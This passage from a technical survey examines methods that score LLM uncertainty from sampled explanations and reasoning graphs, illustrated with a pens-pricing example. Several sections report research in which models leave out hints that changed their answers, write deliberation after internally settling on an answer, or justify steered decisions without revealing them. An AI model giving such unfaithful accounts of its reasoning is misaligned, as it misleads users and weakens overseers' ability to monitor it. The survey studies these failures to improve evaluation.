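H(A) is the entropy of the answers, and H(E | A) is the average entropy of the explanations among responses with the same answer. The pens responses take three routes with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 1.05 nats. The answers contribute 0.50. The four responses that say £6 divide equally between two routes, which is 0.69 nats for 80% of the responses, or 0.55:

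1.05 = 0.50 + 0.55

A method that looks only at answers misses the 0.55. Here that does no harm, because both routes to £6 are valid.

In other cases the hidden part matters. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* that several lines of reasoning can reach the same answer even when some contain inconsistencies or leaps in logic. In the pens example, a response might reason "twelve divided by two is six, so £6", which ignores the discount and gets the right number by luck. The table compares three invented sets of five responses.

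| Responses | Entropy of answers | Entropy of explanations within answers |
|---|---|---|
| All £6: four by groups of three, one by price per pen | 0 | 0.50 |
| All £6: four by groups of three, one by "twelve divided by two" | 0 | 0.50 |
| All £8: five by groups of three, no discount | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same entropy, although one contains only sound reasoning and the other contains a blunder. Entropy measures how much the routes differ, so someone still has to check whether they are valid. In the bottom row, every response makes the same mistake, so comparing the explanations doesn't reveal it, but a person who read just one could notice that the discount is missing. Explanations can therefore help through both their variation and their content, but an entropy score uses only the variation.

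The 0.55 also depends on what counts as the same explanation. If all five responses were worded differently and the method treated each wording as a separate explanation, the total would be 1.61 nats. The answers would still contribute 0.50, and the remainder would double to 1.11 even though the reasoning had not changed.

The split also works in the other direction. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) measures how much entropy remains in the answer once the explanation is fixed. In the pens example, no entropy remains, because each explanation leads to only one answer. The explanations contain all the information in the answers, plus extra information that may be about style or method rather than error.

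### Two meanings of "agnostic"

Da and colleagues call their approach "agnostic to the white box or black box" because it uses explanations as a proxy for reasoning uncertainty. This is true in the sense that the method needs only text. It asks the model for sub-questions, answers and the links between them, then compares the results. The phrase could also mean that the text shows what the model's internal states would show, but being able to run the method on text alone is not evidence of that.

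How plausibly explanations can stand in for a model's internal states depends on which states are meant. The model samples its explanations from a distribution defined by its token probabilities, so enough samples at the right temperature will show how likely each line of reasoning is. However, a line of reasoning with a probability of 1% has only about a 5% chance of appearing in five samples, and about a 63% chance of appearing in a hundred.

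No number of sampled explanations can fully reveal a model's hidden states, because two models could write the same explanations equally often while computing their answers in different ways. Explanations can stand in for hidden states only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model computed its answer. The case for using them is also weaker when a provider returns only summaries of the reasoning, because a second model wrote those summaries.

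### Before the answer or after it

Da and colleagues define an explanation as text that accompanies the answer, so it can come before or after the answer. The order changes what variation among explanations means. If the model writes the explanation first, the sum over explanations describes how the answer came about. If the user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model has already drawn the answer from p(a | q) and draws the explanation from p(e | a, q). The variation then measures how many ways the model can justify an answer it has already given.

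Suppose a model answers £8 immediately, and the user then asks it five times to explain the answer. It might write "four groups of three; £8" every time. The explanations would agree, but only because the answer was already in the context. On another attempt, the model might include the discount and write "£8, less 25%, is £6". That explanation contradicts the original answer, which is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

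Even when a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation may not have influenced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. In the pens example, we could stop R1 after "four groups of three" and check whether the model already answers £6. If it does, the rest of the chain wasn't needed for that answer.

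The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the chains and let the model continue, and the tasks ranked in nearly the same order. How much the model relied on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model relied on its chains more than on any other task except AQuA.

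These tests can show that a model ignores its explanation, but not that the explanation is complete, because the model may rely on both the written steps and something it leaves out.

### Influences that explanations leave out

To find omissions in explanations, researchers add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether it appears in the explanation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the earlier work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models and found that, when a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's.

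Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, with six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged suggestions from the user 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is a matter of judgment. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

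Where the explanation appears makes a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning before the answer with the text presenting the answer to the user, across 10,506 influenced answers from 12 open-weight models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer text | 0.5% |
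| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer text would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. Users of commercial models that hide their reasoning are in a similar position.

Unfaithful explanations that omit an influence on the answer don't stop a method from measuring how much responses vary, but they make it harder to find out why the variation is small. Suppose a prompt about the pens includes "I think it's £8", and all five responses then leave out the discount and answer £8. A low uncertainty score would accurately reflect how little the responses vary, but it would be a poor guide to correctness. The user couldn't tell from the explanations that the hint had produced the agreement, but might find out by asking again without it.

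### Answers that hidden states give away early

A model's internals can show that it has settled on an answer while its text still appears undecided. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss 120B, using three methods to predict the model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning. The first was a probe that used the hidden states. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and could reply that it didn't yet point to an answer.

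On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate early in the reasoning, well before the monitor was. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained on the harder questions.

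In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

An explanation-based score could overestimate uncertainty on a question like this, because it might count the repeated reconsideration as doubt. Counting how often each final answer appears would probably avoid this mistake. At the start of the reasoning, the hidden states are the same for every sample, since the model has read the same prompt. If a well-calibrated probe gives one option a 90% probability at that point, about 90% of the samples should end with that option. Repeated sampling can therefore estimate the same early certainty without access to the hidden states, although it takes more compute.

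Hesitation in the text is still some evidence of uncertainty. The monitor marked each step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above, and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty, but a difference of about two to one makes them weak evidence about any single response. In some settings the hesitation tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, in others it came first, and the pattern changed with the size of the window used to look for it.

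Experiments that alter hidden states provide causal evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an outside tool. A simple probe could predict the decision before the model began to write, in some cases before any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the chain of thought often gave an ordinary justification for the new one, with no sign of the intervention.

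Other results give less support to the idea that models decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, probed hidden states at four points in the reasoning. The AUROC for predicting the decision was between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.631 achieved from text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. Even that final figure may be weak evidence about the model's private state, because by then the hidden states can contain information copied from the reasoning the model has just written.

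A successful probe may also be detecting the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles where the reasoning names several candidates before it settles on one. They took the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. The next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), and the final-answer probe 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate, which fits the findings of Boppana and colleagues. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two tests, so they can't say which of these reversed the result.

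The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Models can often recall an answer without working it out, and their text then lags behind their hidden states. When they need written steps to reach an answer, as they seem to on algebra and the hardest science questions, their text and hidden states change together more closely. Explanations are therefore a better proxy on problems that require written steps, which are also where reasoning uncertainty matters most.

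### Uncertainty in the wording and in the internals

Most faithfulness tests ask what caused an answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, asked the question that matters more here, which is whether the certainty of the text matches the certainty of the internals. They used a separate model to rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, then compared the ratings with three estimates of confidence:

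- DeepConf, which uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.
- RCC, which uses hidden states to decide how much weight earlier parts of the reasoning should have, and combines this with token probabilities.
- Resampling, which restarts the model before a step ten times and counts how often the continuation agrees with the original step.

Across individual steps, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with resampling. For whole chains of thought, the correlation was 0.631 with DeepConf but only 0.104 with resampling. The wording is therefore a moderately good indicator of the kind of internal confidence that DeepConf measures. But the three estimates disagreed about the same chains, so there isn't a single internal uncertainty, and whether explanations can stand in for internal states depends on which measurement of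 those states is meant.

Training can also make a model's wording less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on long chains of thought, which had learned to write with more hesitation and self-correction. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of the text was 0.80 for the original model and 0.46 for the fine-tuned one, while internal confidence, as measured by RCC, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. In reasoning models, prompts that asked for more honest expressions of confidence made almost no difference to how well the wording matched internal confidence.

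These results are about the wording of a single chain. A method that compares several chains by their steps could ignore words such as "perhaps" and "wait", so it might be less sensitive to changes in style.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, connect uncertainty and faithfulness more directly. A strong language model first marks which earlier steps each step logically needs. In R1, for example, the answer needs only the step "25% off is £6". They then use the target model's token probabilities to measure how much it relies on the steps it needs and how much on the rest:

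unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the information the needed steps provide about the answer, and D₁ is the extra information from all the other earlier steps. If D₂ is 0.9 bits and D₁ is 0.1 bits, the unfaithfulness is 0.1. As a check, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B an answer and told it not to mention having received it. On MATH, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 0.031 to 0.050.

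Across five models and three datasets, this measure rose with the entropy of the answer's tokens, with rank correlations from 0.330 to 0.796. If that holds generally, explanations are least faithful when the model is least certain, which is when a user most needs them. Part of the correlation may come from how the two quantities are computed, though. Both use the same token probabilities, and when the needed steps already make the answer almost certain, the other steps can add little. The entropy is also measured after the model has written its reasoning, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model would take.

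Unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with correctness. For Qwen3-30B, it was slightly higher for correct answers on the two maths datasets and higher for wrong answers on questions that required several facts. Filtering out answers with the least faithful explanations therefore wouldn't reliably remove mistakes.

### Predicting errors without faithful explanations

A score can predict errors even if the text it is based on doesn't faithfully describe the model's reasoning. For example, the length of a maths solution can give some warning of an error, even though length doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Explanation-based scores could work the same way if sound explanations tend to accompany correct answers, for whatever reason.

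There is some evidence that they do. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Of the chains they labelled faithful, 76% ended in a correct answer, compared with 48% of the others. This seems to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The experts couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided justifications. Those signs may reflect the quality of the reasoning more than its faithfulness. Visible quality may also be more useful than faithfulness for catching errors.

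The same labels can't show whether a model's text reveals more than its internal states. Shen and colleagues compared ways to detect unfaithful reasoning chains and found that models that read and judged the text did best, while methods based on token probabilities did worst. But the labels came from the text, which gave the methods that read it an advantage.

Not every visible quality of an explanation predicts errors. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, used an entailment model to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, average coherence did not correlate significantly with accuracy. In R5, for example, the mistake in "four groups of three; £8" is a missing step, which does not create a contradiction. The comparison used averages for whole datasets, so coherence could still help to rank individual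 answers.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) is the most direct test of what a chain of thought contains. The researchers put 270 questions on facts and maths to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and had it state its confidence after reasoning for different lengths of time. To make it reason for longer, they added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without any reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. It improved even on factual questions, where extra reasoning didn't make the answers more accurate.

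Podolak and Verma then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, predict the answer from the chains, and used the entropy of its predictions as an uncertainty score. At about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. A reader with no access to DeepSeek could therefore identify its mistakes about as well as its stated confidence did. Podolak and Verma suggest that the stated confidence is mostly a summary of the alternatives that came up in the chain, and that the model has no separate internal estimate of its uncertainty.

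The experiment is good evidence that a chain of thought contains information about errors, but it doesn't show that the chain can replace the model's internal states. It compared the reader's score with stated confidence, which is also text. A probe may find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't state, as Boppana and colleagues found with a larger DeepSeek-R1. The reader's score and the stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently despite having nearly the same AUROC. Each probably caught some errors that the other missed.

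Reading a long chain may also be an inefficient use of tokens. With about 220 tokens per question, DeepSeek's stated confidence after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.72, while semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning had 0.88. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods scored different answers, and reasoning raised accuracy from 37% to 55%. A user who wants better answers has a reason to generate the chain anyway, and can then use it for scoring with little extra computation.

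Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the user does with the result. To decide which answers to send to a human expert, a user needs only a score that tends to rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones on similar questions. To find out why a model keeps making a mistake, the user needs explanations that are at least roughly faithful. If a score flags R5, the user can see that the written solution is wrong because it leaves out the discount. But this doesn't establish that the model overlooked the discount, so a new prompt that stresses discounts might not help.

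A score that relies on an unfaithful signal is also easier to break. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 wrote much more hesitantly than the original with no drop in internal confidence, so a threshold based on hesitant wording would have flagged far more of its answers. Anyone who uses such a score should retest it whenever the model changes.

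## Comparing several explanations of one question

Sampled explanations can differ even when their answers agree, so comparing them provides evidence that counting the answers misses. To turn that evidence into a score, a method needs a rule for when two explanations count as the same. Comparing the exact text won't work, because a model rarely repeats an explanation word for word. Researchers have tried matching individual steps, representing each explanation as a graph and measuring the distance between graphs, and merging all the explanations into one graph.

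These methods require only text, but the text has to contain reasoning steps. If a model's reasoning is hidden, the steps have to come from an explanation in the visible answer.

### Stating a confidence for each step

It is simpler to ask the model to rate its confidence in each step of a single explanation. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with a prompt that asked for numbered steps, a confidence from 0% to 100% after each one, and an answer with an overall confidence. They tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain maths word problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps, and Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

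In a second type of explanation, the model lists the words in the question that mattered most to its answer and rates its confidence in the list. Over both types and all five datasets, the average stated confidence was 94.46%, and most ratings were 100%. One sample response is about Jake, who has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. The model rates all three of its steps at 100%, although two only repeat the question.

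When nearly every explanation gets the same rating, the ratings can't identify the bad ones. These models are from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones state more useful confidence in their answers, but that doesn't show they can rate single steps. Even with a better model, rating the steps can't flag one that is missing. R5 leaves out the discount on the pens, but both steps it contains are correct.

### Matching the steps of two explanations

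Because the stated ratings were so uniform, Tanneru and colleagues also measured how much explanations change when the model tries again:

1. Get one explanation, which serves as the original.
2. Get several more, either by asking the same question again at a temperature of 1 or by asking paraphrases of it. They used five repeats, or ten paraphrases written by InstructGPT.
3. For each step in one explanation, use an entailment model to look for a matching step in the other. Then do the same in the opposite direction.
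4. Calculate the share of steps, over both explanations, that have a match.
5. Average this share over all the comparisons with the original.

For explanations a and b with Nₐ and N_b steps, the agreement in line 4 is

CoTA(a, b) = [Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ)] / (Nₐ + N_b)

E is 1 if two steps entail each other and 0 otherwise, and CoTA stands for chain-of-thought agreement. The final average rises as the explanations become more alike, so it is a confidence score, although the paper calls it an uncertainty. Using it as an uncertainty score requires reversing the sign.

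In the pens example, R1 and R2 have the same three steps, so their agreement is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. R1 and R3 take different routes and have no steps in common, so their agreement is 0. R5 contains only the first two steps of R1, so two of R1's three steps and both of R5's steps have a match, and their agreement is (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. R1 therefore agrees far more with R5, which is wrong, than with R3, which is a valid alternative.

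The table shows the final score for each response when it serves as the original and the other four are the comparisons.

| Original | Answer | Agreement with the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 or R2 | £6 | 1, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.45 |
| R3 or R4 | £6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| R5 | £8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.40 |

The wrong response scores higher than two of the four correct ones, so the AUROC over these five responses is 0.5, no better than guessing. Counting how often each answer appears separates the correct responses from the wrong one perfectly. The AUROC depends on a single classification by the entailment model. If the model classified the last steps of R1 and R3 as matching because both end in £6, the agreement between R1 and R3 would rise to 0.33. R3 would then average 0.42, just above R5.

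Steps that repeat the question raise the score too. Suppose a second response to the peaches question also begins with the two facts about Jake, but then subtracts 11 from 17 and concludes that Steven has 6 peaches. Four of the six steps have a match, so the two responses have an agreement of 0.67, even though one gives the right answer, 28, and the other gives a wrong answer, 6. A user could reduce this effect by deleting steps that only repeat the question before comparing the responses.

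A similar score compares two lists of important words. It is the share of the top three words that appear in the same position in both lists. If one list is "twelve, 25%, £2" and the other is "twelve, £2, 25%", the agreement is 1/3, even though both contain the same three words.

In a fuller version under the same title, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) explain that E is 0 or 1 instead of a probability because a yes-or-no judgment doesn't depend on how well calibrated the entailment model is. They also ran the method with five entailment models and found nearly identical distributions of scores. This is reassuring about the choice of model, but five models that made the same mistakes would also produce similar distributions.

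*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tries to distinguish harmless variation from real errors. The method uses agreement to sort the sampled responses into apparently correct and incorrect groups, looks for a structure shared by the apparently correct ones, and scores every step of each response by how well it fits that structure. In the pens example, R3 would not get a lower confidence score just for being different if the shared structure covered both routes to £6. The method still scores only the steps a response contains, so R5's two steps might both score well. If most responses were wrong, the shared structure would come from the wrong ones.

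### What step agreement predicts

Tanneru and colleagues conclude that more consistent explanations are more faithful. They measured the faithfulness of chains of thought with the early-answering test that Lanham and colleagues used. The test cuts a chain short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. For InstructGPT, they report that explanations that agreed more with each other were also more faithful on four of the five datasets.

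The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the paper measures faithfulness only for whole datasets. This gives the comparison just five data points, from datasets that differ in subject, difficulty and explanation length. Even a perfect trend across them wouldn't show that more consistent explanations are more faithful within a single dataset. The paper's suggestion that the score could serve as a test of faithfulness goes well beyond this result.

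They also report that correct answers have more consistent explanations than wrong answers. This holds on average, but the paper's significance tests give it limited support. They ran 20 comparisons, using GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT on five datasets with both repeated questions and paraphrases. None of the ten differences for GPT-3.5 was significant at the 5% level, while four of the ten for InstructGPT were, all on maths problems. In six of the 20 comparisons, the wrong answers had the more consistent explanations.

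Each dataset had only 100 questions, and the model made few mistakes on some datasets, so these tests could easily miss a real but modest difference. On ASDiv, the effect had the same direction at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Step agreement seems to give some warning of errors on maths problems, at least for InstructGPT, but there is little sign that it does so on the common-sense questions.

### Drawing each explanation as a graph

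A list of steps doesn't show which steps depend on which. Answering "If it is currently summer in Australia, what season is it in Canada?" requires two facts, where Australia is and where Canada is. Neither fact depends on the other, and together they imply that the countries are in opposite hemispheres. A list has to put one fact first, so an explanation that puts them in the other order looks different.

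Da and colleagues therefore have the model produce a graph, using three prompts:

1. Ask which sub-questions the model needs to answer in order to solve the question.
2. Ask for a short answer to each sub-question.
3. Show the model a few examples of finished graphs, and ask it to connect its own sub-questions and answers into a path from the original question to the final answer.

Each sub-answer becomes a node and each sub-question becomes an edge leading to it. For R1's route, the edge "How many groups of three are there?" leads to the node "four", "What do they cost?" leads to "£8", and "What is that after 25% off?" leads to "£6". The method repeats this to get several graphs for the same question, ten in the experiments.

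To compare two graphs, it turns the text of every node and edge into a vector using BERT, a small, separate language model. The penalty for replacing one node with another is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so swapping two phrasings with a similarity of 0.95 adds only 0.05. Edges work the same way. A node with no partner must be deleted, and the penalty is 1 minus its average similarity to the other nodes in its own graph. If R1's discount step had an average similarity of 0.6 to R1's other steps, deleting it would add 0.4, while deleting a step that nearly repeated another would add less. An algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total penalty, and that total is the edit distance between the graphs.

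Topo-UQ, the conference version of Da and colleagues' method, changes the cost of deleting a node. It averages the old cost with the node's similarity to its closest match in the other graph. R1's discount step had an old cost of 0.4, so if its closest match in R5's graph had a similarity of 0.3, deleting it would now cost (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. With a similarity of 0.9, it would cost 0.65. Da and colleagues argue that deleting a node with a close counterpart would lose useful information. But the algorithm would normally pair such a node with its counterpart instead of deleting it, so the lower cost usually applies. As a result, the more completely a step is missing from the other graph, the less it adds to the distance.

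The preprint's formula also makes little use of the graph's structure. It adds the node costs and edge costs, and neither depends on which nodes an edge connects. Two graphs with the same sub-questions and sub-answers but different connections between them would have a distance of zero. Because the costs are totals, longer explanations also tend to produce larger distances.

### From distances to an uncertainty score

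The uncertainty score is the variance of the distances between all pairs of graphs. Da and colleagues interpret a high variance as a sign that the model's reasoning differs a lot between responses, but variance measures how unequal the distances are, not how large they are. If a model produces three graphs and the three distances between them are large but equal, the variance is zero.

| Distances | Average distance | Variance of the three distances | Variance with zeros included |
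|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 3.56 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

In the top row, the three explanations are far apart, yet the variance is zero, as it would be for three identical explanations. The variance is higher in the bottom row, even though the explanations there are much closer together.

The last column is included because the definition can be read in two ways. Wang and Zhang write the formula so that each pair of graphs counts once, but the preprint applies the variance to a full table of distances, which includes each graph's zero distance from itself. Including those zeros reverses the order of the two rows and makes the score more sensible, more or less by accident. The effect shrinks as the number of graphs grows, because the zeros make up a smaller share of the table. The average distance avoids this problem and is probably worth calculating alongside the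 variance.

Doubling every distance quadruples the variance. A question that needs long explanations can therefore get a much higher score than one with short explanations, even if the model is equally consistent on both.

### Whose reasoning the graph describes

The model draws the graph in response to separate prompts, so the graph may not describe the reasoning that produced the user's answer. Suppose the user got R5, which gives £8. When asked what it needs to know, the same model might list the discount as a sub-question, answer it correctly and draw a graph that ends in £6. Ten such graphs would agree closely, so the uncertainty score would be low even though a different process produced the £8 answer.

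The prompt for sub-answers widens this gap. As printed, it contains only the sub-question and an instruction to answer it directly. That is enough for "Where is Australia located on Earth?" but not for "What do the pens cost before the discount?", which can't be answered without the original question. The model has to guess unless the original question is still in the conversation.

The examples in the third prompt may also influence the graphs. In the preprint, the sample graph for the question about seasons ends with the incorrect conclusion that it is summer in Canada. The published version has the correct answer, winter.

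A user can reduce the mismatch by checking whether each graph ends in the answer under test and reporting how often it does. A graph that doesn't end in that answer is a useful warning that an edit distance between graphs doesn't show. The user can also have a separate model convert the original explanation into a graph, though this adds that model's errors.

### How well the graph score tracked faithfulness

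Da and colleagues tested the score on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and on GeoQA, a set of geography questions that they wrote themselves. They used five models, and compared the scores with a faithfulness measure that applies the early-answering test to each explanation:

faithfulness = 1 − (share of partial explanations after which the model already gives its final answer)

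The full explanation counts as one of the partial ones, and it always gives the final answer. So if the model reaches £6 only after the third step of R1, the faithfulness is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, the maximum for three steps. An explanation with ten steps can reach 0.9. Part of the difference in faithfulness between two sets of questions may therefore come from the length of their explanations.

A good uncertainty score should correlate negatively with faithfulness. The table gives this correlation for the graph score and for the best of four simpler scores that also compare explanations. One of the four is CoTA, and the other three apply embeddings or an entailment model to whole explanations.

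| Model | GSM8K, graph | GSM8K, best alternative | BoolQ, graph | BoolQ, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

The graph score did best in six of the ten cases. The preprint describes it as consistently better than the alternatives, which the four exceptions contradict. For Phi-4, the correlation had the wrong sign on both datasets. Da and colleagues point out that Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B were the worst of the five models at producing valid graphs, and suggest the method for models that follow instructions well. This fits the Phi-4 results, but the graph score beat the alternatives on both datasets for Llama 3 8B, which had the same difficulty.

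Even the strongest correlation, −0.43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in faithfulness, and it applies to groups of 20 questions, which are less noisy than single questions. The researchers drew 1,000 such groups at random from the same data, so the groups overlap and aren't 1,000 independent tests.

The CoTA figures may also have the wrong sign. The preprint defines CoTA as agreement, as the original paper does, and doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used it as defined, a good result would be a positive correlation, and the −0.40 for DeepSeek-R1 would count against CoTA instead of in its favour. The graph score would then be the best in more of the comparisons, but the table would also contradict the earlier finding that consistent explanations tend to be more faithful.

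All five scores use only text, so this comparison provides no evidence that graphs recover what token probabilities or hidden states would show. It also doesn't test whether the score predicts wrong answers. Faithfulness can't substitute for correctness here, since Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between their measure of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right.

In *GRAPHEVAL*, Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) score a reasoning graph by its coherence and treat lower coherence as higher uncertainty. Uncertainty rose as faithfulness fell in 88.9% of the configurations they tested. The score beat existing methods in 77.8% of comparisons and was 32.5 times faster on average. They also used the graphs to choose between answers, and when this choice differed from the majority vote, it was the more logically sound one 24.9% more often. The 88.9% figure counts configurations,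 so it doesn't measure how strong the relationship with faithfulness was in any one of them.

### Redundant steps

The graphs also make it possible to measure how much of an explanation the model uses. Da and colleagues call a node redundant if it isn't on any path from the question to the final answer:

redundancy rate = redundant nodes / all nodes

Suppose a graph for the pens has nodes for the question, the three steps of R1 and the final answer, plus a sixth node, "£2 is 200p", that leads to no other node. The redundancy rate is 1/6, or 0.17. A search through the graph finds such nodes automatically.

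GPT-4o-mini had a notably high redundancy rate in their tests, while the distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a fairly low one. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini may get its accuracy from searching more widely, and that DeepSeek's training may have rewarded steps that contribute to the result. Both explanations are guesses. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini makes longer lists of sub-questions. The prompts have the model list its sub-questions before it plans the graph, so a longer list will leave more of them unused.

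Da and colleagues present redundancy as a measure of efficiency, not uncertainty, but the redundant nodes could help locate mistakes. If a graph for R5 contained the node "the discount is 25%" with no path from it to £8, the missing path would show where the mistake was. The redundancy rate alone wouldn't distinguish this node from the harmless conversion to pence.

They also sorted the explanations by content. Some state the answer in the first step, some recall relevant facts and narrow down the options, and others do both and then check. They interpreted stating the answer first as a sign that the model saw the question in training and is completing it from memory. This can't be confirmed from the text alone, because a model could also state an easy answer first for style.

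### Merging explanations into one graph

CoTA and Topo-UQ both treat a different route as a sign of uncertainty, so R3 and R4 count against the model even though they are right. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite assumption, that an answer is more likely to be correct if several different routes lead to it. Their method scores answers, not explanations:

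1. Sample ten chains of thought at a temperature of 1, with a prompt that asks for the smallest possible steps.
2. Make a node for the question, a node for every step and one node for each distinct answer. Connect the nodes of each chain in order.
3. Ask a language model whether each step has an equivalent in each of the other chains, and link the equivalent steps in both directions.
4. Score each answer by its position in the graph, and divide by the total for all the answers.

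Line 3 takes many requests, but a small model can handle them. Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and told it to treat two steps as equivalent only if they contain the same reasoning, with no additions or contradictions.

They tried three ways of scoring the answers. CenConf uses Katz centrality, which gives a node a high value if many well-connected nodes lead to it:

K(v) = α Σ K(u) + β

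The sum covers every node u with a link into v. Every node gets the starting value β, and α, set to 0.1, reduces the influence of distant nodes. PathConv counts the paths from the question to each answer. PathWeight first merges equivalent steps into one node, whose weight is the number of steps it replaces. A path's score is the product of its nodes' weights, and an answer's score is the sum of its paths' scores.

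For the pens, suppose the checker links only the matching steps of R1, R2 and R5, and those of R3 and R4. After merging, "four groups of three" and "£8" each have a weight of 3, and "25% off is £6" has a weight of 2. That route to £6 scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. The price-per-pen route has three steps with a weight of 2 each, so it scores 8. R5's route to £8 scores 3 × 3 = 9. PathWeight therefore gives £6 a confidence of (18 + 8) / (18 + 8 + 9) = 0.74.

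| Score | £6 | £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| CenConf (β = 1) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| PathConv | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| PathWeight | 0.74 | 0.26 |

All of them rank £6 first, and R3 and R4 now support it. CenConf gives the two answers similar scores because both start from the same value and the links add only a little.

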